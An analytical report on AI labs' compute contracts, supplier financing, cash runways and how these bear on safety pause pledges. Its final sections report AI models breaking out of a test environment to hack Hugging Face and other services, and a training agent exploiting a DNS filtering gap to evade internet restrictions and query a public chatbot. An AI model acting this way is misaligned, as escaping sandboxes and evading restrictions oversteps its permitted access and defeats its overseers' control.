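Of these, only Broadcom's notes have a published revenue condition. If Anthropic had issued all $42 billion and then missed the revenue targets, the interest rate would rise, adding about $1.7 billion a year in interest. UA.News reports that Broadcom could also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. It would then receive about $49 billion in shares for $42 billion of debt, at the expense of Anthropic's other shareholders. Anthropic owes Broadcom far more than this in rent, whether or not it meets the targets.

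Halting one training run would break none of the conditions directly. Withholding new models would break them only if revenue fell. Slowing the growth of total compute would affect the most funding, but the lab would also need less funding. If OpenAI bought no more AMD chips, for example, it wouldn't need AMD's discount. A lab would have a serious problem only if it lost the funding but still owed the supplier a fixed minimum. Anthropic could be in that position with Google, which can withhold up to $20 billion but is still entitled to at least $114.5 billion.

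### Lucent, Nortel and the telecom bust

Suppliers financed their customers on a large scale during the telecom boom of the late 1990s. New phone and internet companies wanted to build networks but had little revenue, so equipment makers lent them money to buy the equipment. By 2000, Lucent, the largest American equipment maker, had promised its customers about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, roughly a quarter of its annual revenue. Nortel, its Canadian competitor, had promised about $3.1 billion and had $1.4 billion outstanding.

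One of Lucent's biggest borrowers was Winstar, which sold wireless internet connections to businesses. In 1998, Lucent agreed to lend it up to $2 billion, which Winstar used largely to buy from Lucent. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend more, and then sued Lucent. As other customers failed, Lucent both lost future sales and had to write off past loans. It set aside about $2 billion for bad debts in its 2001 financial year. Nortel survived the bust but went bankrupt in 2009, after an accounting scandal and a recession.

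The present deals differ in ways that make a repeat less likely. Lucent mostly made loans, which its customers had to repay. Amazon, Google and Nvidia have mostly bought shares or notes that convert into shares, and a lab doesn't have to buy those shares back if its growth slows. Winstar never earned enough to cover its costs, whereas Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 and has plenty of cash. Much of the fiber that telecom companies laid sat unused for years, while Anthropic says it has too few chips to serve its customers.

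Other differences make the present deals riskier. Unused fiber kept much of its usefulness, and later internet companies bought it cheaply. AI chips lose value within a few years whether or not anyone uses them. The sums are also much larger. Broadcom's possible exposure to Anthropic alone is about as large as the AI chip revenue it expects next year, while Lucent's promises to all its customers equaled a quarter of its annual revenue. The comparison isn't exact, because Broadcom's exposure will build up over several years as it delivers chips, and those chips will have some resale value. But Broadcom is taking this risk on a single lab, whereas Lucent's was spread over many customers.

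### How much of the demand is circular?

The International Monetary Fund fears that these ties could cause a "triple whammy" if AI proves less profitable than expected, according to Yeni Şafak. Share prices would fall, companies would find their debts harder to repay, and suppliers would not receive the revenue that labs had promised them. Amazon, for example, could lose sales to Anthropic in the same month that its Anthropic shares lose value.

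Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, told Fortune that supplier guarantees such as Broadcom's may make individual loans safer while concentrating risk in the wider financial system, UA.News reports. The ratings agency Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that its risk would rise if it made several such deals in a short time. Khaleej Times reported the warning in an article about Broadcom's second deal, which came less than five months after the first.

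Suppliers reply that the demand is real and that their own money pays for only a small part of it. In a November 2025 memo to analysts, Nvidia said that its investments were small compared with its revenue and that the companies it invested in earned most of their money from customers other than Nvidia. Some independent analysts agree that the demand is real. Bob O'Donnell of TECHnalysis Research told Reuters that incentives had helped AMD win some sales, but that customers badly wanted an alternative to Nvidia.

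The labs' accounts mostly support the suppliers. About 9% of OpenAI's revenue in 2025 came from two of its investors, Microsoft and SoftBank, and only about 2% came from Microsoft, the one that sells it compute. The cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. That share overstates how circular the revenue was, because the cloud companies were mostly passing on payments from other businesses that use Claude, and kept a fee.

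Supplier money is also a small part of what Anthropic has promised to spend. At the end of June, the company could still draw as much as $77 billion in notes from Amazon, Broadcom and Google, according to Hindustan Times. That is the sum of the $42 billion, $15 billion and $20 billion in the arrangements described above, and less than 9% of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments. Customers, lenders and other investors will have to provide the rest.

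But the IMF is concerned about what happens if growth falls short, and real demand today doesn't rule that out. Supplier money could also matter far more in a bad year than over the whole life of the contracts. The $77 billion from suppliers is more than the $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes for compute in the year to September 2027. However, Anthropic can't draw the whole amount at once, and over half of it comes from Broadcom, which lends only against rent and may stop lending after a default.

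## What different kinds of slowdown would cost a lab

A slowdown could cause a bad financial year for a lab or barely affect its accounts, depending on what the lab stops doing. A lab that halts a training run can use the chips to serve customers, but one that refuses new capacity may still have to pay for chips it doesn't use.

### Payments already made and payments still due

Economists call a cost sunk if the company can't recover it whatever it decides next. The money a lab has spent on a half-trained model is sunk, so it shouldn't affect the decision whether to finish the model. A future payment that the lab can't cancel shouldn't affect the decision either, because the lab owes it whether or not it finishes the model.

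Suppose a lab owes $70 billion for compute next year. If it keeps developing new models, it expects revenue of $100 billion and other costs of $20 billion. If it stops, it expects revenue of $80 billion and other costs of $16 billion.

profit if it continues = 100 − 20 − 70 = $10 billion

profit if it stops = 80 − 16 − 70 = −$6 billion

Stopping costs the lab $16 billion, and it would cost the same if the compute bill were only $10 billion. But with the larger bill the lab makes a loss, and without cash or credit it couldn't pay its suppliers, which is the bankruptcy risk Amodei described.

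A long contract also prevents a lab from saving on compute by stopping. Suppose $30 billion of the compute is for research. If the lab rented it by the month, stopping would save that $30 billion and leave the lab $14 billion better off. A lab that has already signed a long contract owes the payments either way, so it should ignore them when it decides whether to stop. But stopping would have been much cheaper if it had never signed.

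### When an extra training run costs almost nothing

A lab that is using less than its contract minimum pays nothing extra for another training run. On leased chips, the run costs little more than the electricity. This favors research over inference, because a lab can use any amount of spare compute for research but needs customers for inference.

But training is only this cheap when the chips would otherwise sit idle. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on compute to serve customers, so it earned $6.84 for each dollar of serving compute. If customers are waiting, a lab that uses a chip for training gives up the revenue from serving them. Anthropic still used at least two thirds of its compute for research and internal work, so it presumably expects research to earn more in the long run than the sales it gave up.

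Commitments therefore push a lab toward training mainly when demand is weak, and a slowdown could weaken demand. If a lab withheld a new model and lost customers, it would have spare chips that it could use for research at almost no extra cost. Withholding the model might then speed up the lab's research, unless the lab also capped research compute.

Anthropic was not in that position in late 2026. It was still so short of chips that it bought $5 billion of short-term compute, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. But its compute bill was growing faster than its sales. The bill rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter, as Infobae reports, to about $9.8 billion in the third, and revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to about $1.72.

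### The value of waiting

In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explained why a company should often delay an investment that looks profitable. If the company can't reverse the investment and will learn more by waiting, investing now means giving up the option to avoid a mistake.

Suppose a lab can commit $100 billion to compute. The compute will be worth $160 billion if demand is strong and $60 billion if it is weak, and each outcome is equally likely. Committing now has an expected profit of $10 billion. If the lab waits a year and commits only if demand is strong, its expected profit is half of $60 billion, or about $27 billion after discounting at 10%. Waiting is better unless the delay itself costs more than $17 billion. Even if compute became 20% more expensive during the year, the expected profit from waiting would still be about $18 billion.

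Labs commit early anyway because capacity takes more than a year to build and rivals may buy it first. Once a lab has signed, it has given up the option to delay buying that compute, but it can still delay training. A halted run can usually resume from a saved copy of the model. Releasing a dangerous model is harder to reverse, because the lab can withdraw the model but can't undo any harm the model has caused. The theory therefore supports waiting for test results before a release, even if the lab has already paid for the compute.

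Competition makes waiting less valuable to a lab, because a rival may win the customers in the meantime. Most of that lost value returns if every lab waits.

### Halting a training run

Labs already have to plan for training runs that fail. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that runs can last weeks or months and cost "many millions of dollars" with no guarantee of success, Financial Express reports. Anthropic has also delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. The chips can do other work while training is halted, so the lab mainly loses the revenue the new model would have brought in during the delay.

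OpenAI's trouble with GPT-6.2 gives a rough idea of how much revenue a late model could cost a lab. After the model's disappointing debut, OpenAI's revenue run rate stayed at about $50 billion for two months and was nearly 20% below its internal outlook, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. That implies an outlook of around $62 billion and a shortfall of about $1 billion a month by the end of November. The outlook was for the whole quarter, so OpenAI could still have closed part of the gap in December. A disappointing model is also an imperfect proxy for a late one, because a lab that halts a run doesn't know how well the finished model would have sold.

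At $1 billion a month, a year-long pause in a training run would cost OpenAI less than a tenth of the money on its balance sheet. But the monthly loss would probably grow as rivals released better models. If all the leading labs paused similar runs for the same time, none would lose customers to a newer model, and each would lose only the growth that new models bring to the whole market.

### Capping compute for research and training

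A cap on research compute costs a lab little if the lab can sell the freed compute. Serving customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026. Moving all its compute to serving would have raised the company's serving capacity at least 3.7-fold, and a cap of one third on research would have raised it about 2.2-fold.

The first freed chips would be easy to use, because Anthropic could stop buying short-term compute. Selling the rest would probably require lower prices. How much lower depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which usage rises when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant, the price at which a lab can sell k times as much is:

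new price = old price × k^(−1/ε)

The table shows the result for k = 3.7, assuming that Anthropic has no customers waiting at the old price.

| Elasticity (ε) | New price, as a share of the old one | Revenue, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 0.27 times |
| 1 | 27% | The same |
| 1.5 | 42% | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 52% | 1.9 times |

A price cut would raise the lab's revenue only if the price elasticity of demand were above 1. Anthropic told investors that its quarterly revenue growth rose from 48% to 132% after it cut the price of a model launched in November 2025, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July 2026 and that its revenue rose by nearly 50% in that quarter. Both examples suggest that demand responds strongly to price.

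But in both cases the lab was also selling better models. Anthropic's coding tool took off early in 2026, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 in September. A lab that had capped its research would be cutting prices on aging models. Price cuts don't always produce fast growth, either. The analyst Henry Blodget calculated that Anthropic's monthly revenue growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September, when it cut its Opus prices by 20%.

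Malik Ahmed Khan of Morningstar argues that even a 90% price cut wouldn't shrink total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace. That condition matters because some of the growth comes from new models that can do more kinds of work. New models have also made serving cheaper. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and greater efficiency. With less research, a lab would have fewer such savings to pass on.

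A moderate cap would therefore probably cost Anthropic little while it is short of compute. Moving all research compute to serving customers would be riskier, because the company would have to sell several times as much of a product it was no longer improving.

### Withholding new models

Withholding a finished model saves nothing, because the lab has already paid to train it. The lab also loses the model's revenue while it holds the model back.

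Models less than six months old brought in 80% of Anthropic's quarterly revenue, but that figure probably overstates this loss because it partly reflects how quickly existing customers upgrade.

Recent setbacks at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that falling behind for a quarter or two slows or stops a lab's growth before it reduces revenue. thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to models that users disliked and to strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, but Anthropic's revenue still rose by $5.4 billion that quarter. OpenAI's run rate stopped growing after GPT-6.2 but didn't fall.

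Neither lab had stopped releasing models, though, and a long gap between releases would be worse. Yeni Şafak cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by about four months. The Chinese company Moonshot sells Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Opus 5.5. After several months without a release, Anthropic might have to compete with similar models on price. On the developer platform Vercel, open models handled more than half of text traffic in August, but Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the spending. Customers evidently pay a large premium for models they consider better, and Anthropic could lose that premium if its models stopped improving.

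Customers who pay by use can leave fastest, and they provide most of Anthropic's revenue. Its five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue. OpenAI has about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). People who subscribe out of habit may be slower to switch to a better model.

If all the leading American labs withheld models together, customers would have less reason to switch between them. But this might protect the labs for only about four months if developers of open models kept going.

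### Cutting the growth of total compute

Compute commitments most directly hinder a slowdown in which a lab stops increasing its total compute. The lab would have to cancel capacity it has ordered, let someone else use it or leave it idle.

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend about $39 billion a year on compute. It has $70.7 billion of committed payments due in the year to September 2027, and an average of about $117 billion a year from then until the end of 2030. If it held its compute at the third-quarter level and couldn't cancel or resell anything, it would pay about $31 billion in the first year, and then about $78 billion a year, for extra compute it no longer wanted.

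Anthropic could avoid some of this cost by giving notice to SpaceXAI. In November, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts circulated online, saying that Anthropic wouldn't extend the SpaceX contract beyond mid-2027. According to Infobae, Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. His reply suggests that SpaceX wouldn't contest Anthropic's exit.

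It isn't clear how much of the $70.7 billion Anthropic could save this way. finanzen.at's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1 Shows $895 Billion in Spending Commitments* (2026) counts the full SpaceXAI ceiling in the $900.9 billion total, but doesn't say how much of it belongs to the next twelve months. Spread evenly, the Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums come to about $33 billion in that year, and SpaceXAI's full fee would add at least $31 billion. That would leave less than $7 billion for Broadcom, Nscale, Lambda and data-center leases, which seems too little unless the cloud minimums start well below their average. The $70.7 billion may therefore include only the payments Anthropic can't cancel. If it does include the full fee, Anthropic could save roughly $9–16 billion in that year by giving notice as early as possible.

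A lab can reduce its growth much more cheaply by not signing new contracts. OpenAI, for example, doesn't have to buy the last five gigawatts of AMD chips. But because labs order 12 to 18 months ahead, a decision made in December 2026 would mostly affect capacity due in 2028. If every lab stopped growing at once, each would also struggle to find anyone to take its unwanted chips.

### How long the cash would last

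A lab's runway is the time until it uses up its cash. The calculation below estimates how long each lab could last without new models if it raised no more money. Each quarter:

cash at the end = cash at the start + kR − O − F

R is revenue, and k is the share of it left after partner fees and marketing. F is the fixed compute payment, and O is all other spending. Revenue either stays flat, falls 10% a quarter (34% in a year) or falls 25% a quarter (68% in a year). Flat revenue is roughly what a lab could hope for if all its rivals stopped too. The fastest decline is close to losing the 80% of revenue that comes from recent models within about a year.

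Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised about $81.3 billion in a November share sale, according to IBTimes UK. Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani* reports that seven suppliers and partners, including Broadcom, Google and Nvidia, also agreed to buy $26 billion of shares at the offer price, but it is unclear whether the $81.3 billion includes that money. The original offer of 825 million shares at $70–78 would have raised at most $64 billion, so Anthropic must have sold more shares, charged a higher price or counted some of the suppliers' purchases. The calculation adds $81 billion to the September balance and ignores fees, which gives Anthropic $213 billion in starting cash.

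The other assumptions for Anthropic are:

- Revenue starts at the third-quarter level of $16.96 billion.
- Partner fees and marketing take 20% of revenue, about the same share as in the first half of 2026.
- Other costs are $2 billion a quarter. The 15% adjusted operating margin reported by *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) implies about $1.2 billion, presumably before stock pay and one-off charges, and the rest leaves room for hiring.
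- Compute payments are $70.7 billion in the first year and $117 billion a year after that.

OpenAI starts with $130 billion and quarterly revenue of $10 billion. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion, so OpenAI's costs were about $20.9 billion. That excludes $2.6 billion of stock pay, which doesn't use up cash, according to Life.ru's *Заработали $10 млрд, потеряли почти $11 млрд*. The calculation doesn't deduct partner fees from OpenAI's revenue because OpenAI records only its own share of some sales through cloud partners, while Anthropic records the full amount.

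OpenAI hasn't published its payment schedule, so the table gives one version in which its costs stay at the third-quarter level and another in which the Oracle contract adds $30 billion in 2027 and $60 billion in 2028. The second version may count some Oracle spending twice, since OpenAI was already using part of the Abilene site. All the runways start in October 2026.

| Revenue without new models | Anthropic | OpenAI, costs unchanged | OpenAI, with Oracle's payments |
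|---|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | 44 months | 36 months | 20 months |
| Falls 10% a quarter | 33 months | 26 months | 18 months |
| Falls 25% a quarter | 29 months | 22 months | 17 months |

Either lab could survive a year without new models. After that year, Anthropic would have $162–189 billion left, and OpenAI would have $44–64 billion even after paying Oracle. The second year would be much harder. Anthropic would then owe $117 billion a year, and if its revenue had fallen by 25% a quarter, it would be taking in only about $21 billion a year.

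For OpenAI, the payment schedule matters more than how fast its customers leave. With the Oracle payments included, the fastest revenue decline shortens the runway by only three months compared with flat revenue. Even without a deliberate slowdown, OpenAI would run short of cash if its revenue stopped growing. Its operating losses in the second and third quarters of 2026 were $21 billion. The $20 billion it was trying to raise would cover less than two quarters at that rate, so a pause that frightened investors could hurt it as much as one that drove away customers.

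Anthropic's runway could be longer than the table shows, because the calculation leaves out its $15 billion bank credit line, the notes it can issue to suppliers, and interest on its cash, which came to more than $1 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch. Starting from October's higher run rate would add about eight months to the flat case.

Giving notice to SpaceXAI would help more. If the payment schedule includes SpaceXAI's full fee until mid-2029 and Anthropic stops paying it from July 2027, the runway in the fastest decline would be about seven months longer. With flat revenue, Anthropic would still have about $33 billion at the end of 2030. Flat revenue could then cover its committed payments, which average about $30 billion a year from 2031, although the first of those years will probably be more expensive than the average.

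### If every lab slowed down together

The flat-revenue row assumes that an industry-wide pause would stop customers from leaving, but a pause might also start a price war. If every lab moved its research compute to serving customers, the supply of inference could increase several-fold. Each lab would already have paid for its chips, so it would gain from any extra sale that covered its electricity and partner fees. If all the labs cut prices to fill their chips and the market's elasticity was below 1, their combined revenue would fall.

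Labs could avoid much of this by also slowing the growth of their total compute, but their purchase commitments make that the most expensive kind of slowdown to do quickly. A joint pause would be easiest while customers were still waiting for capacity.

A glut would also make cheating more tempting. With idle chips, a lab could secretly start a training run at almost no extra cost, and it could win many customers if its rivals had stopped. Each lab would know that the others had the same opportunity. In a shortage, a lab would have to give up sales to cheat.

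A lab that slows down alone faces different risks. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic warned investors its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints. A lab that paused alone could keep its prices up for longer, because other labs would still be using most of their chips for research. But it would lose customers to better models and could win them back only by catching up.

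### Could secured capacity make stopping easier?

Compute commitments arguably also make a pause easier. A lab with plenty of chips can stop training and support itself by selling inference, while a lab short of chips may need a better model to grow.

Anthropic's accounts partly support this argument. In the first half of 2026, the company had about $10.8 billion left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, or 66 cents of each dollar of revenue. It spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use. Sales of Claude therefore more than covered that compute, and Anthropic could have been very profitable if it had served customers and done no research.

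The commitments for later years are much larger. Understanding AI estimates that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup them. Under the runway assumptions, Anthropic would need about $156 billion a year from late 2027 to break even, or 2.3 times its third-quarter rate. If it doubled its total compute and used all of it for serving, it would have about 7.4 times its earlier serving capacity. It could then cut its average price by almost 70% and still break even, as long as it sold all of that capacity.

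To sell that much at that price, the lab would need a demand elasticity of about 1.7. That isn't impossible after the growth of 2026, but no lab has shown that it can sell that much more of an older model by cutting its price. Meanwhile, competitors' new models and cheap open models would reduce demand for the older ones.

Secured capacity helps a pausing lab if the capacity has already been delivered and customers want it. Capacity due in 2028 is riskier, because the lab has to pay for it whether or not the shortage lasts. A lab that might want to pause would do best with chips it could use immediately and give up later. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI come closest to this, although SpaceX can also end them.

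## Pause pledges and the pauses of 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all promised to stop training or releasing models if certain dangers appear. Making this pledge costs a lab almost nothing, but keeping it can cost billions of dollars, and more if the lab has since signed large compute contracts. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work over safety problems, even though both had large bills to pay.

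### When a promise to stop is credible

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that others will believe a promise only if the person making it will still want to keep it when the time comes, or will suffer for breaking it. He noted that companies benefit from the legal "right" to be sued, because otherwise nobody would lend to them or sign contracts with them. Google can rely on being paid by Anthropic because it can sue over a missed payment, but nobody has a contract that lets them sue Anthropic for training a model it had promised not to train.

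Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), showed why a government may announce the best plan available and later abandon it, even if nothing unexpected has happened in between. Economists call this time inconsistency. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't build dams there. But people expect the government to protect houses once they exist, so they build there anyway, and the government then builds the dams.

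A lab can sincerely promise to pause, then sign ten years of compute contracts and no longer want to keep the promise. Its suppliers can predict this, so they have little reason to prepare for a pause.

A lab will keep its pledge if:

H + P > G

H is the value the lab puts on the harm it would avoid by stopping, and P is the penalty for breaking the pledge. G is what the lab gains by carrying on:

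G = L − s + b × V

L is the revenue the lab would lose by stopping, minus what it would save on costs other than compute, and s is what it would save on compute. Stopping also raises the chance of bankruptcy by b, and V is what the owners would lose in a bankruptcy.

If a lab would lose $20 billion of revenue by stopping for a year and save $4 billion on costs other than research compute, L is $16 billion. If it rents $30 billion of research compute by the month, it can cancel all of it, so G is −$14 billion and the lab would keep the pledge even if breaking it carried no penalty. If it has signed long contracts and can't reuse or resell the chips, it saves nothing on compute, and G is $16 billion. If stopping also raises its chance of bankruptcy by ten percentage points, and the owners would lose $500 billion in a bankruptcy, G rises to $66 billion.

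The contracts have made a promise to pause $80 billion more expensive to keep, and $50 billion of that comes from the risk of bankruptcy. A lab with more than a year's cash would add almost nothing to that risk by pausing for a few weeks. A large fixed bill should therefore have little effect on a promise to stop for two weeks, though it could make a lab break a promise to stop for two years.

A lab that was sure a model would cause a catastrophe would put H far above these figures. But labs are more likely to face an ambiguous test result, and the company that judges its seriousness also has to pay for the compute.

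The legal penalty for breaking a pledge is small. SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but the fine is at most $1 million per violation. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The threat of resignations, lost customers or lawsuits from people harmed by a lab's models may do more to make the lab keep its pledge.

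Schelling also described how an army can make its threat to fight more believable by burning the bridge behind it. A lab's firm compute contract can have a similar effect, whether or not the lab intends it. Competitors can see that stopping would be expensive for the lab, so they have less reason to expect it to join a slowdown.

### What the labs promised

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels and set out the precautions each level required. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build models outpaced its ability to take those precautions. The policy allowed for looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

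Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training" if one became necessary, with customers keeping access to existing models. It made this promise two years before its first large compute contract. By late 2026, it had enough cash to survive more than two years without new models, which would support a pause. But it had also signed at least $430 billion of firm contracts, and as far as outsiders know, none has a clause that lets it exit for safety reasons.

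In version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the unconditional pause. It now promises to publish its plans for safety work and regular reports on risk. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In November 2026, the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored 65, 62 and 60 on an index compiled by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). With scores this close, Anthropic could reasonably say that no lab had a significant lead.

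In its oldest pledge, made in its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. It kept the right to decide which projects shared its values, so outsiders can't tell whether the condition has been met. Compute contracts need not prevent OpenAI from keeping this pledge, because it could offer the other project the capacity it still had to pay for.

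In October 2023, OpenAI said it was preparing a policy with a range of actions to protect against catastrophic outcomes. At the time, a Deployment Safety Board it shared with Microsoft had to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. This gave Microsoft, one of OpenAI's compute suppliers, a say in whether a model could go on sale. The board did not decide which models to train.

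The policy became the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published in December 2023. OpenAI promised not to release a model if it still posed more than a medium risk after safeguards, and not to develop one further if that risk was above high. The April 2025 revision allowed OpenAI to release high-risk models with suitable safeguards, and didn't rule out releasing a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one, according to TechRider's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing its safety commitments. OpenAI did keep a strict rule that if a model reached a critical level of capability, it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level.

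In its May 2024 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said it would "put on hold further deployment or development" or take other precautions, such as more precise tests, if a model came close to a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025, it added that whether it adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

### Did compute bills weaken the pledges?

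The labs gave competition as the reason for weakening their pledges, and none publicly blamed its compute bills. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also cited slow progress on regulation. OpenAI's 2025 exception and Google DeepMind's condition both depend on what other developers do.

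The timing also suggests that compute bills weren't the main reason companies weakened their pledges. Anthropic had about $55 billion of minimum purchases at the end of 2025, shortly before it dropped the unconditional pause, and its current minimums with Google and Amazon only began in April and May 2026. OpenAI revised its framework three months before it agreed to its Oracle deal. Google mostly owns the hardware it uses, yet it made its pledge conditional too. Competition alone seems to be enough to weaken a pledge.

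Compute bills could still have played a part. A lab that dropped a safety pledge because of its bills would be unlikely to say so, and Anthropic was probably already negotiating its next contracts in February 2026. That month, Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that ordering too much compute could bankrupt the company. A lab with large fixed payments also has more to fear from losing customers to a rival, so the effects of compute bills and competition are hard to separate. The evidence fits a weaker claim, that compute bills make competition more dangerous for a lab and so make an unconditional pledge harder to restore later.

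### Calls to slow down together

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that models they were testing had broken into other organizations' systems. The companies then began to call publicly for slower development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay published on September 12, Amodei proposed that labs let outside evaluators work inside them, coordinate the pace of progress with one another, and seek cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first of these on its own. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to the news agency ANI. An open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* also called for slower development.

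OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in how serious the stakes are (quoted in Willison, 2026). He also argued that the world would need powerful, well-behaved AI to protect infrastructure and defend against rogue agents. If he is right, a lab that stops entirely also stops building such defenses, so he had a reason to favor a slower pace over a full stop.

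Anthropic told investors much the same about slowing down alone. According to thezvi, it said in its prospectus that it would bring in the evaluators but would do the rest only if the whole industry did. It also said it would lose to its rivals unless it "closed the loop", meaning that its AI systems took over building better ones. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so the prospectus is probably a better guide to Anthropic's plans than a voluntary pledge.

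Whether a joint slowdown could last depends on what a lab would gain by carrying on while the others stopped. Suppose a lab values a joint pause at 8 and a race at 4. If carrying on alone is worth 6, the lab will pause as long as it trusts the others to do the same. If carrying on alone is worth 10, it will race whatever the others do. Having chips that are paid for but idle moves a lab toward the second case. Evaluators inside the labs could have the opposite effect by making it harder to train a model in secret.

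Amodei's second and third steps still depended on someone else agreeing. A lab that pledges to slow down only if others do can keep its pledge without ever slowing down. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September was also voluntary.

### OpenAI's August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, safer way to execute code, then decided case by case which work could resume.

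OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and earns a reward for good results. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes how OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer while it did smaller training runs and gathered more evidence about its models' behavior. It restarted the large run on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

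The pause affected only research, and OpenAI kept selling its existing models. It halted a training run and placed a narrow cap on some kinds of research, but did not reduce OpenAI's total compute. OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a dollar figure.

OpenAI now has automated systems check what its most capable models do when they use tools. This lasting addition to its workload takes an estimated 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. A lab that has to pay for idle chips could use them for monitoring at almost no extra cost, so large commitments could make this kind of safety work cheaper.

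During the same weeks, OpenAI had to apply its strictest pledge for the first time. On August 7, it said it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the critical level in cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks with little or no human help. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and said it would ask government agencies and independent organizations to test the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI confirmed on September 1 that Astra was at the critical level and began releasing it two days later.

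OpenAI can argue that it kept its pledge, since it had promised to halt development only until it had specified good enough safeguards. It wrote those safeguards and decided for itself that they were sufficient. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework at the time. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI considered the 2023 version obsolete for models that can hack on their own. The changes it announced in August would tighten the rules by requiring stronger evidence of safe behavior throughout training, but a lab that can rewrite its pledge when the condition for pausing arises could also loosen it.

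### OpenAI's September pause

On September 20, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web for a person who had written a blog post. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, the internet's address book, and used that gap to send questions to a public chatbot. Its first successful question was about the capital of France. It then sent 18 more, 14 of which contained clues from its task, according to Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026).

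OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the reward system had correctly penalized the behavior. OpenAI therefore gave up whatever it had spent on that model, which a lab that treats past spending as sunk should be willing to do.

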